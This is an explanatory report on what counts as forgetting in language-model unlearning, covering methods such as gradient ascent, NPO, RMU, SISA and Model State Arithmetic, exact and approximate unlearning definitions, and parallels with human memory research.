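# What counts as forgetting in a language model: restored weights, matched behaviour or lasting removal

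## How a language model holds a fact and what unlearning tries to undo

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer carries chosen data or a chosen fact. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term in 2015 for systems that could forget specified data and everything derived from it, as Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues recount in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026). Much of the work now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers disagree about how to make these models forget and, more awkwardly, about what would count as success.

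Privacy law first motivated the field. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, like privacy statutes in Canada and California, lets people ask a company to delete their personal data. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning*, interpret these laws as also covering the data's influence on any model trained on it. Copyright holders want something similar for books and song lyrics. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI, and courts have begun to rule on whether a model itself contains copies of works. A Munich court held in 2025 that ChatGPT contained copies of certain lyrics, while an English court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not contain copies of works. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, want to remove dangerous knowledge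 that would help someone build a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack, so that a user who tricks a model past its refusals still can't extract it.

### Weights, predictions and facts

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input text. One complete setting of the weights is a parameter state. Given a text, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In Lemley and Cooper's example, a model may give "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon" after "The dog barked at the". To produce a passage, software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

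Training sets the weights. At each step the training software compares the model's predictions with real text and computes a loss, normally minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of one half costs about 0.7, a probability of one in a hundred about 4.6. The gradient records, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved a little. Gradient descent then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with fresh text:

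$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step.

This procedure doesn't store each fact in a particular place. A sentence that gives someone's birthplace slightly changes a great many weights, and the next sentence, on another subject, changes many of the same weights again. Lemley and Cooper observe that one can point to the 1s and 0s that make up a text file. Even the builders of a language model, however, typically cannot tell exactly what it retains or where. The model can still contain the information in full. When Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" and always took the most likely next token, it continued with the verbatim text of the first Harry Potter novel.

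Researchers know roughly where a model stores facts. Current models use a design called the transformer, in which some layers move information between words and others, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, process one position at a time. Factual recall depends mainly on the MLP layers. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), when a strong signal for a person or thing enters such a layer, the layer's fixed weights add several associated facts at once. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) starts from the finding that language models pack facts into their weights at the best rate information theory allows. With facts packed that tightly, few weights are likely to serve only one fact. The paper does show that facts can be edited by replacing a whole MLP layer, but it used layers constructed for the purpose.

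Features also share a layer's dimensions, which researchers call superposition. A feature is a property the network tracks, such as being a city, and a layer of dimension *n* may represent many more than *n* features, as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) puts it. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours represented in two dimensions. If the colours are three evenly spaced arrows on a flat page, no two are at right angles, so a change that weakens the signal for red also shifts the signals for green and blue. This interference does little harm in normal use, mainly because few concepts are active at once, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024). It matters more when someone wants to remove red without affecting green and blue.

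*Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports that odd artificial sequences can be removed from a model with little damage, whereas removing memorised natural prose tends to degrade the model's general language ability. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) found that knowledge is harder to unlearn the more often it appeared in the training data, so the fact that Montreal is a city in Canada should be harder to remove than one researcher's phone number.

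### The data and the models

An unlearning request comes with, or has to be turned into, a forget set, which is the training data whose influence should be removed. The rest of the training data is the retain set. Developers train the original model on all the data and the retrained model from scratch on the retain set only. An unlearning method turns the original model into the unlearned model. If $A$ is the training procedure, $D$ the full data and $S$ the forget set, the original model is $A(D)$ and the retrained model is $A(D \setminus S)$.

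The obvious way to judge unlearning is to compare the result with the retrained model, but hardly anybody has one. Retraining a large model for each request costs too much, and outside auditors cannot access the proprietary data (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*). Two training runs on identical data also end in slightly different weights, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Exact unlearning, the strictest standard, therefore compares probability distributions over weights rather than two individual models.

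In this report, restoration means returning a model's weights to a state they were in before training on the forget set, or would have been in if the model had never trained on it, while adaptation means moving them to any new state that passes a stated test of forgetting. Much of the dispute is about whether forgetting requires restoration or whether adaptation is enough.

### The standard methods

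Most unlearning methods still use gradient descent but change the loss it minimises. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) write the general objective as a weighted sum of a forget loss, a retain loss and, optionally, a penalty for moving far from the original weights. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

Gradient ascent simply flips the training objective, in the description that Lizzo and Heck give in *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026). Write $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the continuation $y$ after the text $x$. The method minimises the average of

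$$\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$$

over the forget set, which drives the probability of those continuations towards zero. Training went downhill on these examples, so the thinking goes, and going uphill should roughly undo it. On its own, gradient ascent is a form of local unlearning, meaning that it uses only gradients computed on the forget set. It is also unstable. The logarithm has no floor, and the push does not fade once an example is gone. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, watched general ability fall quickly to zero and the output turn to gibberish, a failure they named catastrophic collapse.

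Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is their remedy. It minimises the average of

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+r^{\beta})$$

where $r$ is the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set continuation, divided by the probability that the original model gave it, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The resulting gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied, for each example, by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start the two probabilities are equal and the multiplier is 1. With $\beta = 1$, once an example's probability has dropped to a hundredth of its original value, the multiplier is about 0.02 and the method all but leaves that example alone. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent. For a simple logistic model Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights drift away in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with its logarithm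 under NPO. The drift is slower, then, but it is still drift, and nothing in the forget loss itself points towards the retrained model.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works inside the network, on the activations, which are the numbers a layer produces while the model processes a text. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, give its forget loss as the squared distance

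$$\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \|^2$$

summed over the tokens $t$ of the forget text. $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the activation in the model under revision, $\mathbf{u}$ a random direction fixed in advance and $c$ a scaling factor. Text on the unwanted topic thus comes to produce a meaningless signal for the later layers to work with. Li and colleagues describe a close relative, CUT, which steers towards a "novice" direction: the activations for a prompt announcing a novice in the subject, minus those for an expert. It cut a 7-billion-parameter model's score on biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%, while a broad knowledge test slipped only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Such results do not carry over to every model. When Atil and colleagues tried RMU on four open models of similar size, their combined score for forgetting and retained ability barely moved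 on three of them.

The retain-set term is added to any of these. It is usually the ordinary training loss on the retain set, but RMU instead penalises departures from the original model's activations on retained text. Strengthening the term does not always weaken forgetting. As Zhang and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 2, forgetting and general ability both improved, and forgetting worsened only at higher weights. They conjecture that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while the forget term removes its content, so the model answers fluently but wrongly, much as a retrained model would. But the term protects only what the retain data cover. When Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia text, CUT removed knowledge of introductory virology along with the hazardous material.

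### A request about data and a request about a fact

The literature uses "unlearning" for both removing particular training data and removing a fact, but these are different goals. Triantafillou and colleagues propose calling the first "untraining". On their account, untraining aims for a model like one trained without the forget set, while removing a fact aims for a model like one trained without any example of that fact, including examples outside the forget set.

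In their example, somebody withdraws two circles and a star from a collection of shapes. A model trained on the rest still gets the two circles right, since plenty of other circles are left to learn from, but it gets the star wrong. Both outcomes satisfy the data request. Which one occurs depends on memorisation, which they measure as the probability of a correct prediction when the example is in the training data minus the probability when it is not. If that difference is near zero, the right response to a data request is to leave the model as it is, whereas a fact request over the same examples would require a large change.

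The two requests are nearly the same for a phone number that appears on a single web page, but they have almost nothing in common for the location of Montreal.

Data requests and fact requests need different tests. A membership inference attack, which tests whether a given text was in the training data, suits a data request well. It is the wrong test for a fact request, because a model could pass it on every page of the forget set and still answer the question from other pages. Fact requests are also hard to turn into a complete forget set because, as Xu and colleagues note, facts may derive from records that nobody has identified. According to Qiu and colleagues, the usual workaround is to build a forget set from sample texts about the person or topic. Whether removing the samples' influence also removes the fact has to be tested, and the early evidence is discouraging. Triantafillou and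 colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods designed for a complete forget set failed catastrophically when researchers had found only part of the corruption. Another difficulty is that one could infer the target fact from other facts. Derived capabilities fit neither kind of request. These are general skills or habits that came from the forget set but extend beyond its examples, and there may be no natural subset of the data whose absence would define their removal.

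### One birthplace, four models

Edda Marlowe is an invented potter born in Ghent. The original model completes "The birthplace of Edda Marlowe is" with "Ghent" nearly every time, and Marlowe wants the fact removed. Suppose the forget set contains every page that gives her birthplace. If one encyclopaedia entry had stayed in the retain set, a retrained model might still name Ghent without violating a data request. Four developers each return a model that fails to name the city.

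The Marlowe pages happened to come last in training, so the first developer only had to restore the weights saved just before the model trained on them.

The second ran NPO with a retain term. This produced new weights that perhaps no training run without the Marlowe pages would have reached. But when the model is asked for the birthplace, its answers vary among cities much as a retrained model's would. If its predictions match the retrained model's within a stated tolerance, the two have retrain equivalence.

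The third suppressed the fact by teaching the model to reply that it cannot discuss private individuals. "Ghent" is still in the weights, and an oddly worded prompt might bring it out.

The fourth model has undergone erasure, meaning its weights no longer hold the knowledge in any form. Neither clever prompts nor reading the activations can recover it. The model may still behave quite differently from a retrained one, for instance by producing nonsense whenever Marlowe's name comes up.

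All four models get the same result on a check that only looks for the word "Ghent". People who think unlearning means restoration would accept only the first model. Those who care about matching a retrained model would also accept the second. The third may be adequate for a company that only has to keep the birthplace out of the model's output. Someone worried about determined attackers would reject the third, trust the fourth, and want to examine the inside of the second before deciding. One way to do this is relearning, further training after which forgotten knowledge returns, though what it reveals is disputed.

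The sections below first look at what forgetting means in people, then test these views in turn. Only the first view requires particular weights, either those the model once had or those that retraining could have given it. The other three accept any weights that pass the right test.

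## What forgetting means in the study of human memory

Memory researchers have long argued over whether a person has forgotten something only when no trace of it remains, or as soon as it no longer comes to mind. In *Forgetting* (2007), Michael Davis, Elizabeth Loftus, David Rubin and John Wixted each give their view in a short chapter.

### The strong form of forgetting

Davis starts from the strictest standard, the "strong form of forgetting", in which the original memory is so completely gone that no technique could bring it back. To establish this, a researcher would have to observe every cellular and molecular change that occurred when the memory formed, then show that all of them had fully reversed. Any remaining change might allow the person to retrieve some of the memory or relearn the material with less effort.

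Davis imagines an organism so simple that its short-term memory consists of one chemical tag on one protein. If the tag comes off, the organism has forgotten in the strong form. But nobody can measure this in a real organism, and perhaps nobody ever will in a complex one. Davis concludes that the strong form of forgetting is not scientifically useful, because it can probably never be proven.

Davis does count one human case as strong forgetting, though of a trivial kind, since nothing remained to retrieve the memory from. For years Davis's mother, who had dementia, could confidently name Dearborn, Michigan, as her own mother's birthplace, even when she no longer seemed to know who Davis was. By the age of 90 she had lost this memory too, and a scan showed no cortical cells left.

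The case of Davis's mother doesn't fit the definition, however. The cells that held the memory had died, so her brain had not returned to its state before she learned about Dearborn. Davis does not remark on the difference between this erasure and the one-protein organism's restoration to its earlier state.

Davis prefers the term "retrieval failure", whose possible causes include interference from other memories, poor cues and total erasure. The term does not cover everything that people call forgetting. Davis doubts that the number of a hotel room from thirty years ago ever entered long-term memory, in which case there was nothing to forget or retrieve.

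Wixted agrees that total erasure is a poor subject for research, since some cue that nobody has tried might always turn up a remnant. But Wixted finds retrieval failure too loose. You may fail to name an acquaintance because she is in uniform today and wore casual clothes when you met, which is a poor cue rather than a case of forgetting. Wixted therefore holds the cue fixed and says that forgetting has occurred when

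$$p(R_{t_1}\mid q) > p(R_{t_2}\mid q)$$

Here $p(R_{t_1}\mid q)$ is the probability of retrieving the item from long-term memory at an earlier time, given the cue $q$, and the other term is the same probability at a later time. If someone given the cue "Maria" recalls the restaurant name "Maria's Cocina" on Monday but not a month later, they have forgotten it. The definition does not specify why the probability fell.

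Loftus asks what happens to a memory when a later falsehood seems to replace it. A witness sees a car run a red light, hears somebody call the light green, and later remembers it as green. The original memory may have changed, or it may be intact but harder to reach. Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that neither has to be true, because the witness may never have stored the colour, or may remember both versions and trust the other person.

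Researchers can check whether a falsehood impairs the original memory by leaving the false answer off the test. People who saw a stop sign, and later read that it was a yield sign, choose between a stop sign and a no-parking sign. If the falsehood did not impair their memory, they should do as well as people who never read it. In some studies they did, but in several others they did worse. Worse performance suggests impairment, but the memory could be either damaged or blocked, and Loftus considers it impossible to prove that the original is ever destroyed.

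### Loss or failed access

Philosophers have said little about what forgetting is. In *Forgetting*, Frise (2018) distinguishes four questions that people don't separate in everyday talk: whether forgetting is a state or a process, whether it consists in losing something or in failing to reach it, whether a momentary failure counts or only a permanent one, and whether forgetting is all-or-nothing or comes in degrees.

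The simple access failure theory, which says you forget whatever you are not recalling, is too broad. It would mean that everybody is forgetting almost everything they know, almost all the time. A moment ago you probably weren't recalling what you did last night, but you hadn't forgotten it. The theory would still be too broad if it covered only things a person is trying to recall, because someone else could try to recall what you did last night and fail, having never known. Memory can also fail by inventing details, which is not forgetting.

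Timothy Williamson holds that forgetting is always a process. Frise disagrees, giving the example of someone who learns a list of obscure astrophysics terms and much later cannot reproduce it. The process of forgetting may have ended long ago, but the person is still in a state of having forgotten.

Frise thinks the information loss theory is the most promising existing account of forgetting, though it faces a counterexample. The theory holds that people forget something only if, and because, they lose a record of it from long-term memory. A record is lost if it is deleted or if it can't be retrieved even with good cues. In the counterexample, you decide to call a friend at noon, but at noon you are busy and don't think of it. You forgot to call, but an alarm would have reminded you, so the intention was neither deleted nor inaccessible.

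Frise's replacement is the LEAD theory, short for learning, access failure and dispositional. A person forgets something, to a certain extent and at a certain time, if and only if three conditions hold:

1. The person has learned it by then.
2. The person fails to that extent to access it internally.
3. The person either intends to access it or finds it inaccessible to that extent.

The missed phone call meets the last condition through intention, and an old locker combination meets it through inaccessibility. The word "internally" excludes cases like watching a video of what you did a year ago, which does not count as remembering it. The process of forgetting is then a change from a lesser state of forgetting to a greater one.

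On this theory, a person can forget something and still know it. For example, a quiz contestant may know that the fifth US president was James Monroe but be unable to recall the name. This fits how people use the word "forget", but it means that forgetting doesn't guarantee the knowledge is gone, so it is too weak a standard for removing a dangerous fact from a model.

### Savings in relearning

A memory that no longer comes to mind can still shorten the work of learning the same thing again. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, in *Memory*, a book of 1885, used this to measure what remains. Ebbinghaus, who was the only subject, learned lists of 13 nonsense syllables until two recitations went without error, waited between twenty minutes and 31 days, and learned them again. The measure is the share of the original time saved:

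$$Q(t) = \frac{L - L_t}{L}$$

where $L$ is the time the first learning took and $L_t$ the time relearning took after a delay $t$. If relearning takes half as long, the saving is 0.5; if it takes just as long, the saving is zero. Ebbinghaus saved 58% after 19 minutes, about a third after a day and still about a fifth after a month. By then the decline was so slow that Ebbinghaus expected the last effects to disappear only after an indefinitely long time.

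Murre and Chessa (2023), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, prove that under one assumption the saving equals the fraction of the memory's strength that has survived. Suppose strength grows in proportion to study time, at a rate $\nu$. The first learning builds a strength of $\nu L$, and after the delay a fraction $f(t)$ of it remains. Relearning has to make up the difference, so

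$$\nu L f(t) + \nu L_t = \nu L$$

and therefore $Q(t) = f(t)$, however well the person learned the list at first. The assumption fits Ebbinghaus's own data well. In one experiment Ebbinghaus went through a set of lists 32 times and finished learning them the next day. The formula predicts about 837 seconds for the second day; it took 863.

Savings of different sizes are hard to compare if learning is not linear. People also get better at learning nonsense syllables with practice, so some of the time saved may not come from memory of the particular list. Ebbinghaus wanted to compare relearning with the work needed when no memory trace exists, but the same person's first attempt only approximates that.

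A saving also doesn't show what form the remaining memory takes. Ebbinghaus describes three older theories, in which memories lie intact beneath later ones, sink into mere tendencies, or break into parts. Any of the three could produce a saving.

### Memories that remain but cannot be reached

Neuroscientists can now label the cells that are active while a mouse learns something and later switch those cells on with light. These are called engram cells, because an engram is the physical trace of a memory. In *Forgetting as a form of adaptive engram cell plasticity* (2022), Tomás Ryan and Paul Frankland propose that all forgetting involves rewiring that moves engram cells from an accessible state, in which natural cues can reactivate them, to an inaccessible one. In Trinity College Dublin's *Why do we forget?* (2022), Ryan compares such a memory to the contents of a safe whose code you can't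 remember. The rewiring is adaptive in that it helps the animal fit its surroundings. The two researchers think the rewiring responds to mismatches between what the animal expects and what it finds, which makes forgetting a kind of learning.

Ryan's laboratory tested this in *Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression* (O'Leary, Bruckner and colleagues, 2024), using mice's preference for new objects over familiar ones. A day after seeing an object, mice spent more time with a new one, but after two weeks they showed no preference. When the researchers activated the engram cells for three minutes just before the two-week test, the preference returned. A brief reminder with the original objects had the same effect. Untrained mice needed more than five minutes with the objects to form a memory that lasted an hour, so the reminded mice had not simply learned from scratch. They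 might still have relearned quickly from a partial trace, and only five mice received the reminder.

The researchers could also speed up forgetting. After a week, mice that had repeatedly returned to the empty training box no longer preferred the new object, while other mice still did. When the researchers used light to silence the engram cells during those visits, the mice kept the memory. O'Leary and colleagues acknowledge that mice from the empty box may have explored the old object because they were surprised to see it again.

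The mice that forgot naturally had as many labelled cells as before, but the spines on those cells, the small protrusions through which neurons receive signals, were sparser and smaller than they had been a day after training. These mice behaved as if they had never seen the object, although their brains had not returned to their untrained state and still held a usable memory of it.

Researchers disagree about how far this extends. In *Can Forgetting Be Due to Changes in Engram Cell Plasticity?*, Gisquet-Verrier (2022) accepts that forgetting is reversible but doubts that changes in the connections between engram cells explain it. In earlier experiments, mice showed a fear response when light activated their engram cells, even though a drug had stopped those connections from strengthening after training. By contrast, *Default mode network connectivity predicts individual differences in long-term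 forgetting* presents evidence from people that stored memories degrade. O'Leary and colleagues also allow that some forgetting may destroy the engram.

Even inspecting the neurons that originally carried a memory can wrongly suggest that it is gone. *Creating true and false memories from forgotten information in Drosophila* describes fruit flies that had learned to avoid an odour and then forgotten. The trace had disappeared from the original neurons, but reminders brought the memory back with the help of circuits that do not drive behaviour.

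### Forgetting as a virtue

Michaelian (2010), in *The Epistemology of Forgetting*, argues that normal human forgetting approximates a virtue, a mean between the vices of forgetting too much and remembering too much. Amnesia illustrates the first vice. Michaelian's example of the second is Jill Price, known in the research as AJ, who could recall what she had done on every Easter for most of her life. Her memory gave her no apparent advantage in her studies or on IQ tests, and she spent much of her time recollecting the past.

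Michaelian takes human long-term memory to be practically unlimited, so the argument rests on our limited capacity to search memory rather than on limited storage. Each search takes time, and so does sorting through the results. If you want your current telephone number, it helps not to retrieve the old ones too. Most of them are probably still in storage, so a strong enough cue could bring one back if it mattered.

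Michaelian limits the claim to human memory in the environments people normally live in. A creature with unlimited computing power would have no need to forget. A shortage of room arguably forces artificial neural networks to forget because their storage overlaps, but this does not normally happen in brains.

### From people to models

*"Forgetting" in Machine Learning and Beyond* (Sha, Nunes and Haller, 2024) has already related the work of Frise, Michaelian, and Ryan and Frankland to machine learning, emphasising how selective forgetting can improve models and protect privacy. The comparisons that follow, with the four models that no longer output Edda Marlowe's birthplace, are this report's own.

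All four models have forgotten by Wixted's test, because the same prompt now produces "Ghent" less often than before. The third model, which refuses to discuss private individuals, is a less clear case under LEAD. If it still works out "Ghent" internally and then declines to say it, it resembles a person keeping a secret, which Frise would not call forgetting. It resembles the forgetful mice only if ordinary prompts no longer activate the fact. The word "suppression" covers both cases, and someone who sees only the output may not be able to tell them apart.

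LEAD also requires that the fact was once learned. A retrained model never learned where Marlowe was born, so strictly speaking it has forgotten nothing. An unlearned model that matches it, in weights or in predictions, is therefore closer to never having known the fact than to having forgotten it. People who forget are not usually in that position. Ebbinghaus, for example, needed less time to relearn lists after a month than he had needed to learn them at first.

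The difference between a data request and a fact request also has a human counterpart. People often forget their evidence but keep the belief, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* discusses as the problem of forgotten evidence. Someone may entirely forget the page that mentioned Ghent and still know that Marlowe was born there.

Loftus's restricted test would apply directly to language models. If an unlearned model answers "Bruges", a tester can offer it only Ghent and Antwerp and see whether it does better than a retrained model. The retrained model could also be the baseline Ebbinghaus lacked, a learner with no trace of the material.

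Human forgetting and forgetting in a model differ most in their purpose. For Michaelian, forgetting is a virtue when people lose track of what they no longer need. Marlowe's birthplace has to go because she wants it gone, even though the model's users may still find it useful. Inaccessibility suits a person, who may need the memory again, but it is a defect in a model whose builders want to keep knowledge from an attacker. Rubin writes that something can only be called forgotten relative to the cues at hand. A person meets few cues for a given memory, while an attacker with a copy of a model can try millions of prompts or train it further.

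The methods of checking for forgetting also differ. Michaelian notes that people rarely meet exactly the same cue twice outside the laboratory, but a tester can give two models an identical prompt. Davis gave up on the strong form because nobody could confirm that every molecule had returned to its original state, whereas a developer can compare two sets of weights number by number.

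## The view that unlearning restores the weights

Suppose a developer could give Edda Marlowe a model whose weights were identical to those of a model that had never trained on her pages. No test, including any invented later, could show that this model had ever named Ghent. Prompting the model, reading its activations and training it further all start from the weights, so identical weights give identical results, apart from any randomness in the test itself. A developer who only checks outputs can't rule out that an untried prompt would reveal what the model learned from her pages.

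Davis's objection that nobody could ever confirm such a complete return does not apply here, because developers routinely save checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights at one moment in training. But it is often unclear which set of weights they should compare with.

### Three possible targets

A model with a single weight shows the problem. The weight starts at 0, and each training example moves it halfway to the example's value. Training on 12 moves the weight to 6, and then training on 8 moves it to 7. Somebody then asks for the 12 to be deleted.

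Unlearning could aim for the earlier state, the weight just before the model trained on the 12, which is 0. But going back to 0 also discards what the model learned from the 8. Unlearning could instead aim for the counterfactual state, the weight the model would have had if it had trained only on the 8, which is 4. The two targets are the same only when the unwanted data came last, as the Marlowe pages did for the developer who restored a saved checkpoint. In a large model, the difference can amount to months of training.

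The counterfactual state also depends on the randomness in real training. If the single weight could have started at either 0 or 4, training on the 8 alone would have ended at either 4 or 6. The third target is therefore a probability distribution over the states that training without the data might have produced.

Fixing the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices, doesn't clearly pick out a single state. Removing examples changes which of the others get grouped together, so it isn't obvious what "the same run without them" would be. Baluta (2023) reports in *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* that rounding differences of about $10^{-14}$, which arise when a computer adds the same numbers in a different order, made training runs diverge within five passes through the data.

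Some models have none of these difficulties. Suppose a model consists only of the mean of its data. The mean of 2, 4 and 9 is 5. If somebody deletes the 9, the model must become 3, and any other number is wrong. The developer doesn't even need the remaining data, since the old mean, the count and the deleted value are enough:

$$\frac{3\times 5-9}{2}=3$$

When a model is a single number chosen to minimise the total squared distance to the data, the random seed and the order of the data don't affect the result, because only one number achieves the minimum. A neural network's loss, however, has many low points, and a small change in the data can lead training to a different one.

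### Exact unlearning and its relaxation

Exact unlearning adopts the third target. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that only this standard and its approximations deserve the name "machine unlearning". Let $A$ be the training procedure, $D$ the full data and $S$ the forget set, as before, and let $U$ be the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if, for every $D$, every $S$ and every collection $W$ of parameter states,

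$$\Pr[U(A(D),S)\in W]=\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in W]$$

If retraining would end in state X 30% of the time and in state Y 70% of the time, unlearning must produce X and Y at the same rates. An unlearned model can end in Y where retraining would have ended in X and still meet the definition. Retraining from scratch also meets it, though two retraining runs would almost never produce the same weights. A developer who always returned the same retrained model would fail, because the results would not vary as they should.

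So even the strictest standard in the field does not require one specific set of weights. It applies to the unlearning procedure, and nobody can tell whether a procedure meets it by examining a single model. The argument about undetectable traces still holds statistically, because any test gives the same distribution of results on unlearned models as on retrained ones.

A common relaxation, borrowed from differential privacy, allows the two distributions to differ a little. Unlearning is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-approximate if

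$$\Pr[U(A(D),S)\in W]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in W]+\delta$$

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a negligible $\delta$, a test that flags 10% of retrained models can flag at most about 11% of unlearned ones. With both numbers at zero, unlearning is exact again.

Researchers can prove such guarantees for simple models. Suriyakumar and Wilson (2022), in *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal*, assume a loss with a single lowest point, like the mean's. Their algorithm uses the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate where the lowest point moves when an example is removed, shifts the weights there, and adds random noise to hide the remaining error. For $m$ deletions from $n$ examples, the error is at most proportional to $m^2/n^2$, so a few deletions from a large dataset need little noise. The proof doesn't cover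 language models because their losses don't have a single lowest point.

Suriyakumar and Wilson also found a gap in the guarantee. Developers usually train several versions of a model with different settings and keep the one that does best on held-out data. Without the deleted examples, they might have chosen different settings, in which case correcting the weights under the old settings would produce the wrong model. Suriyakumar and Wilson proved that every approximate method published by then fails in this situation.

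*Forget Unlearning*, a paper from the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning, shows that even a retrained model may not protect a deleted record if people decide what to delete after seeing earlier models. Suppose another potter sees the first model give Ghent as Marlowe's birthplace and, alarmed, has her own page removed. Her absence from the next model then reveals something about Marlowe, even though the developer retrained without either potter's page. The guarantee that no test can find a trace therefore depends on the forget set having had no influence on the retain set.

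### Methods that aim at restoration

Developers can arrange training in advance so that each deletion request requires retraining only part of the model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes SISA, a method by Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues that divides the data into shards and trains a separate network on each. The finished model combines the networks' predictions. When a request arrives, the developer retrains only the network whose shard held the data. With ten equal shards, one deletion takes about a tenth of the computation of a full retraining, but ten deletions, one in each shard, take about as much as a full retraining.

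SISA's unlearning is exact only relative to its own training procedure. It produces the sharded model that training without the data would have given, and a sharded model may be worse than a single network trained on the whole dataset. SISA also can't help a developer who has already trained a model in the ordinary way.

Amnesiac machine learning instead has the developer store the changes that each piece of data makes to the weights during training, and later subtract the changes that came from the forget set. This takes much less computation than retraining, but it generally doesn't reach the counterfactual state. In the one-weight model, the 12 moved the weight from 0 to 6, a recorded change of 6. Subtracting 6 from the final weight of 7 leaves 1, but the right answer was 4. The error arises because the 8 moved the weight by only 1 when starting from 6, but would have moved it by 4 when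 starting from 0. The deleted example still affects the final weight through the size of that later step. This dependence on training order makes restoration hard in general, and a later section returns to it.

Model State Arithmetic (MSA) tries to correct for this. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Past*, take a checkpoint $\theta_0$ from before the model met the forget set and train it further on the forget set alone, which gives weights $\theta_1$. The difference $\theta_1-\theta_0$, the forget vector, estimates what the data did to the weights. They subtract a multiple of it from the final model $\theta_D$:

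$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}}=\theta_D-\alpha(\theta_1-\theta_0)$$

They compute a second vector if retained data are available, using a sample of those data no larger than the forget set, and add a multiple of this vector. The computation needed for a request then grows with the size of the forget set rather than with that of the full training data.

In the one-weight model, the forget vector is 6, and $\alpha=\tfrac12$ gives $7-3=4$, which is the counterfactual state. One half is right because the later step halved the effect of the 12. In a real network, later training preserves some effects of the forget set, shrinks others and changes the direction of others, so no single $\alpha$ can be right for every weight.

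Earlier methods computed a similar vector by training the final model on the forget set. Rezaei and colleagues suspect that this gives an imprecise estimate because the final model has already learned the data. In their experiments, using an older checkpoint worked much better. Checkpoints saved shortly before the model saw the unwanted data worked best, but some saved hundreds of billions of tokens earlier were still effective.

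They tested MSA on three benchmarks. In TOFU, a model must forget some of 200 fictional authors. In RESTOR, it must forget false statements about well-known people and things, and in MUSE-Books, it must forget books. MSA was competitive with existing methods on all three and often beat them. On TOFU and RESTOR, its models behaved more like models trained without the forget set, and on MUSE-Books they leaked less to membership inference attacks.

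One TOFU question asks for the name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a particular date in 1930. The answer in the forget set is Moshe Ben-David, who is fictional. A model trained without the forget set answers with the real poet Yehuda Amichai, and so did the model that MSA produced. To score such cases, Rezaei and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was closest in meaning to the forget-set answer, the answer from the model trained without the forget set, or a wrong alternative.

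MSA starts from the idea of restoring weights, but these tests of its success compare answers. They do not show that its weights are near those of any retrained model, and comparing the weights might not be very useful anyway.

### Different weights, same behaviour

The function $f(x)=abx$ has two weights, $a$ and $b$. It multiplies its input by 6 if $a=2$ and $b=3$, and also if $a=1$ and $b=6$. These two models give the same output for every input, although their weights are about 3.2 apart. Changing the first model's $b$ from 3 to 3.1 moves the weights by only 0.1, yet it changes the output for every input except zero.

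Neural networks have many such symmetries. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, doesn't change the function the network computes. A layer of 100 units has about $10^{158}$ such arrangements. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization*, cite this symmetry as one reason distance in weights can mislead, and compare outputs instead.

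Conversely, a tiny change in weights can produce a large change in behaviour, and examples are just as easy to construct. If a model answers "Ghent" whenever a certain score is above zero and "Bruges" otherwise, a weight change that moves the score from 0.01 to −0.01 switches every such answer from "Ghent" to "Bruges".

In image classifiers, weight distance can be a poor measure of how closely an unlearned network behaves like a retrained one. Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026), in *SUPREME*, trained networks to recognise 105 celebrities, removed one person at a time with six unlearning methods, and compared each result with a network retrained without that person. They repeated this for five people and ten random seeds. For a network called ResNet18, all six methods produced weights at nearly the same average distance from the retrained ones, between 31.5 and 32.3, but the resulting networks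 behaved very differently. Training on random labels matched the retrained network's accuracy on the removed person exactly, at a distance of 32.0. Further training on the other people gave a slightly smaller distance, 31.5, but the network recognised the removed person 29 percentage points more often than the retrained network did. With a third method, UNSIR, accuracy on the removed person differed from the retrained network's by 89 points, at a distance of 32.3.

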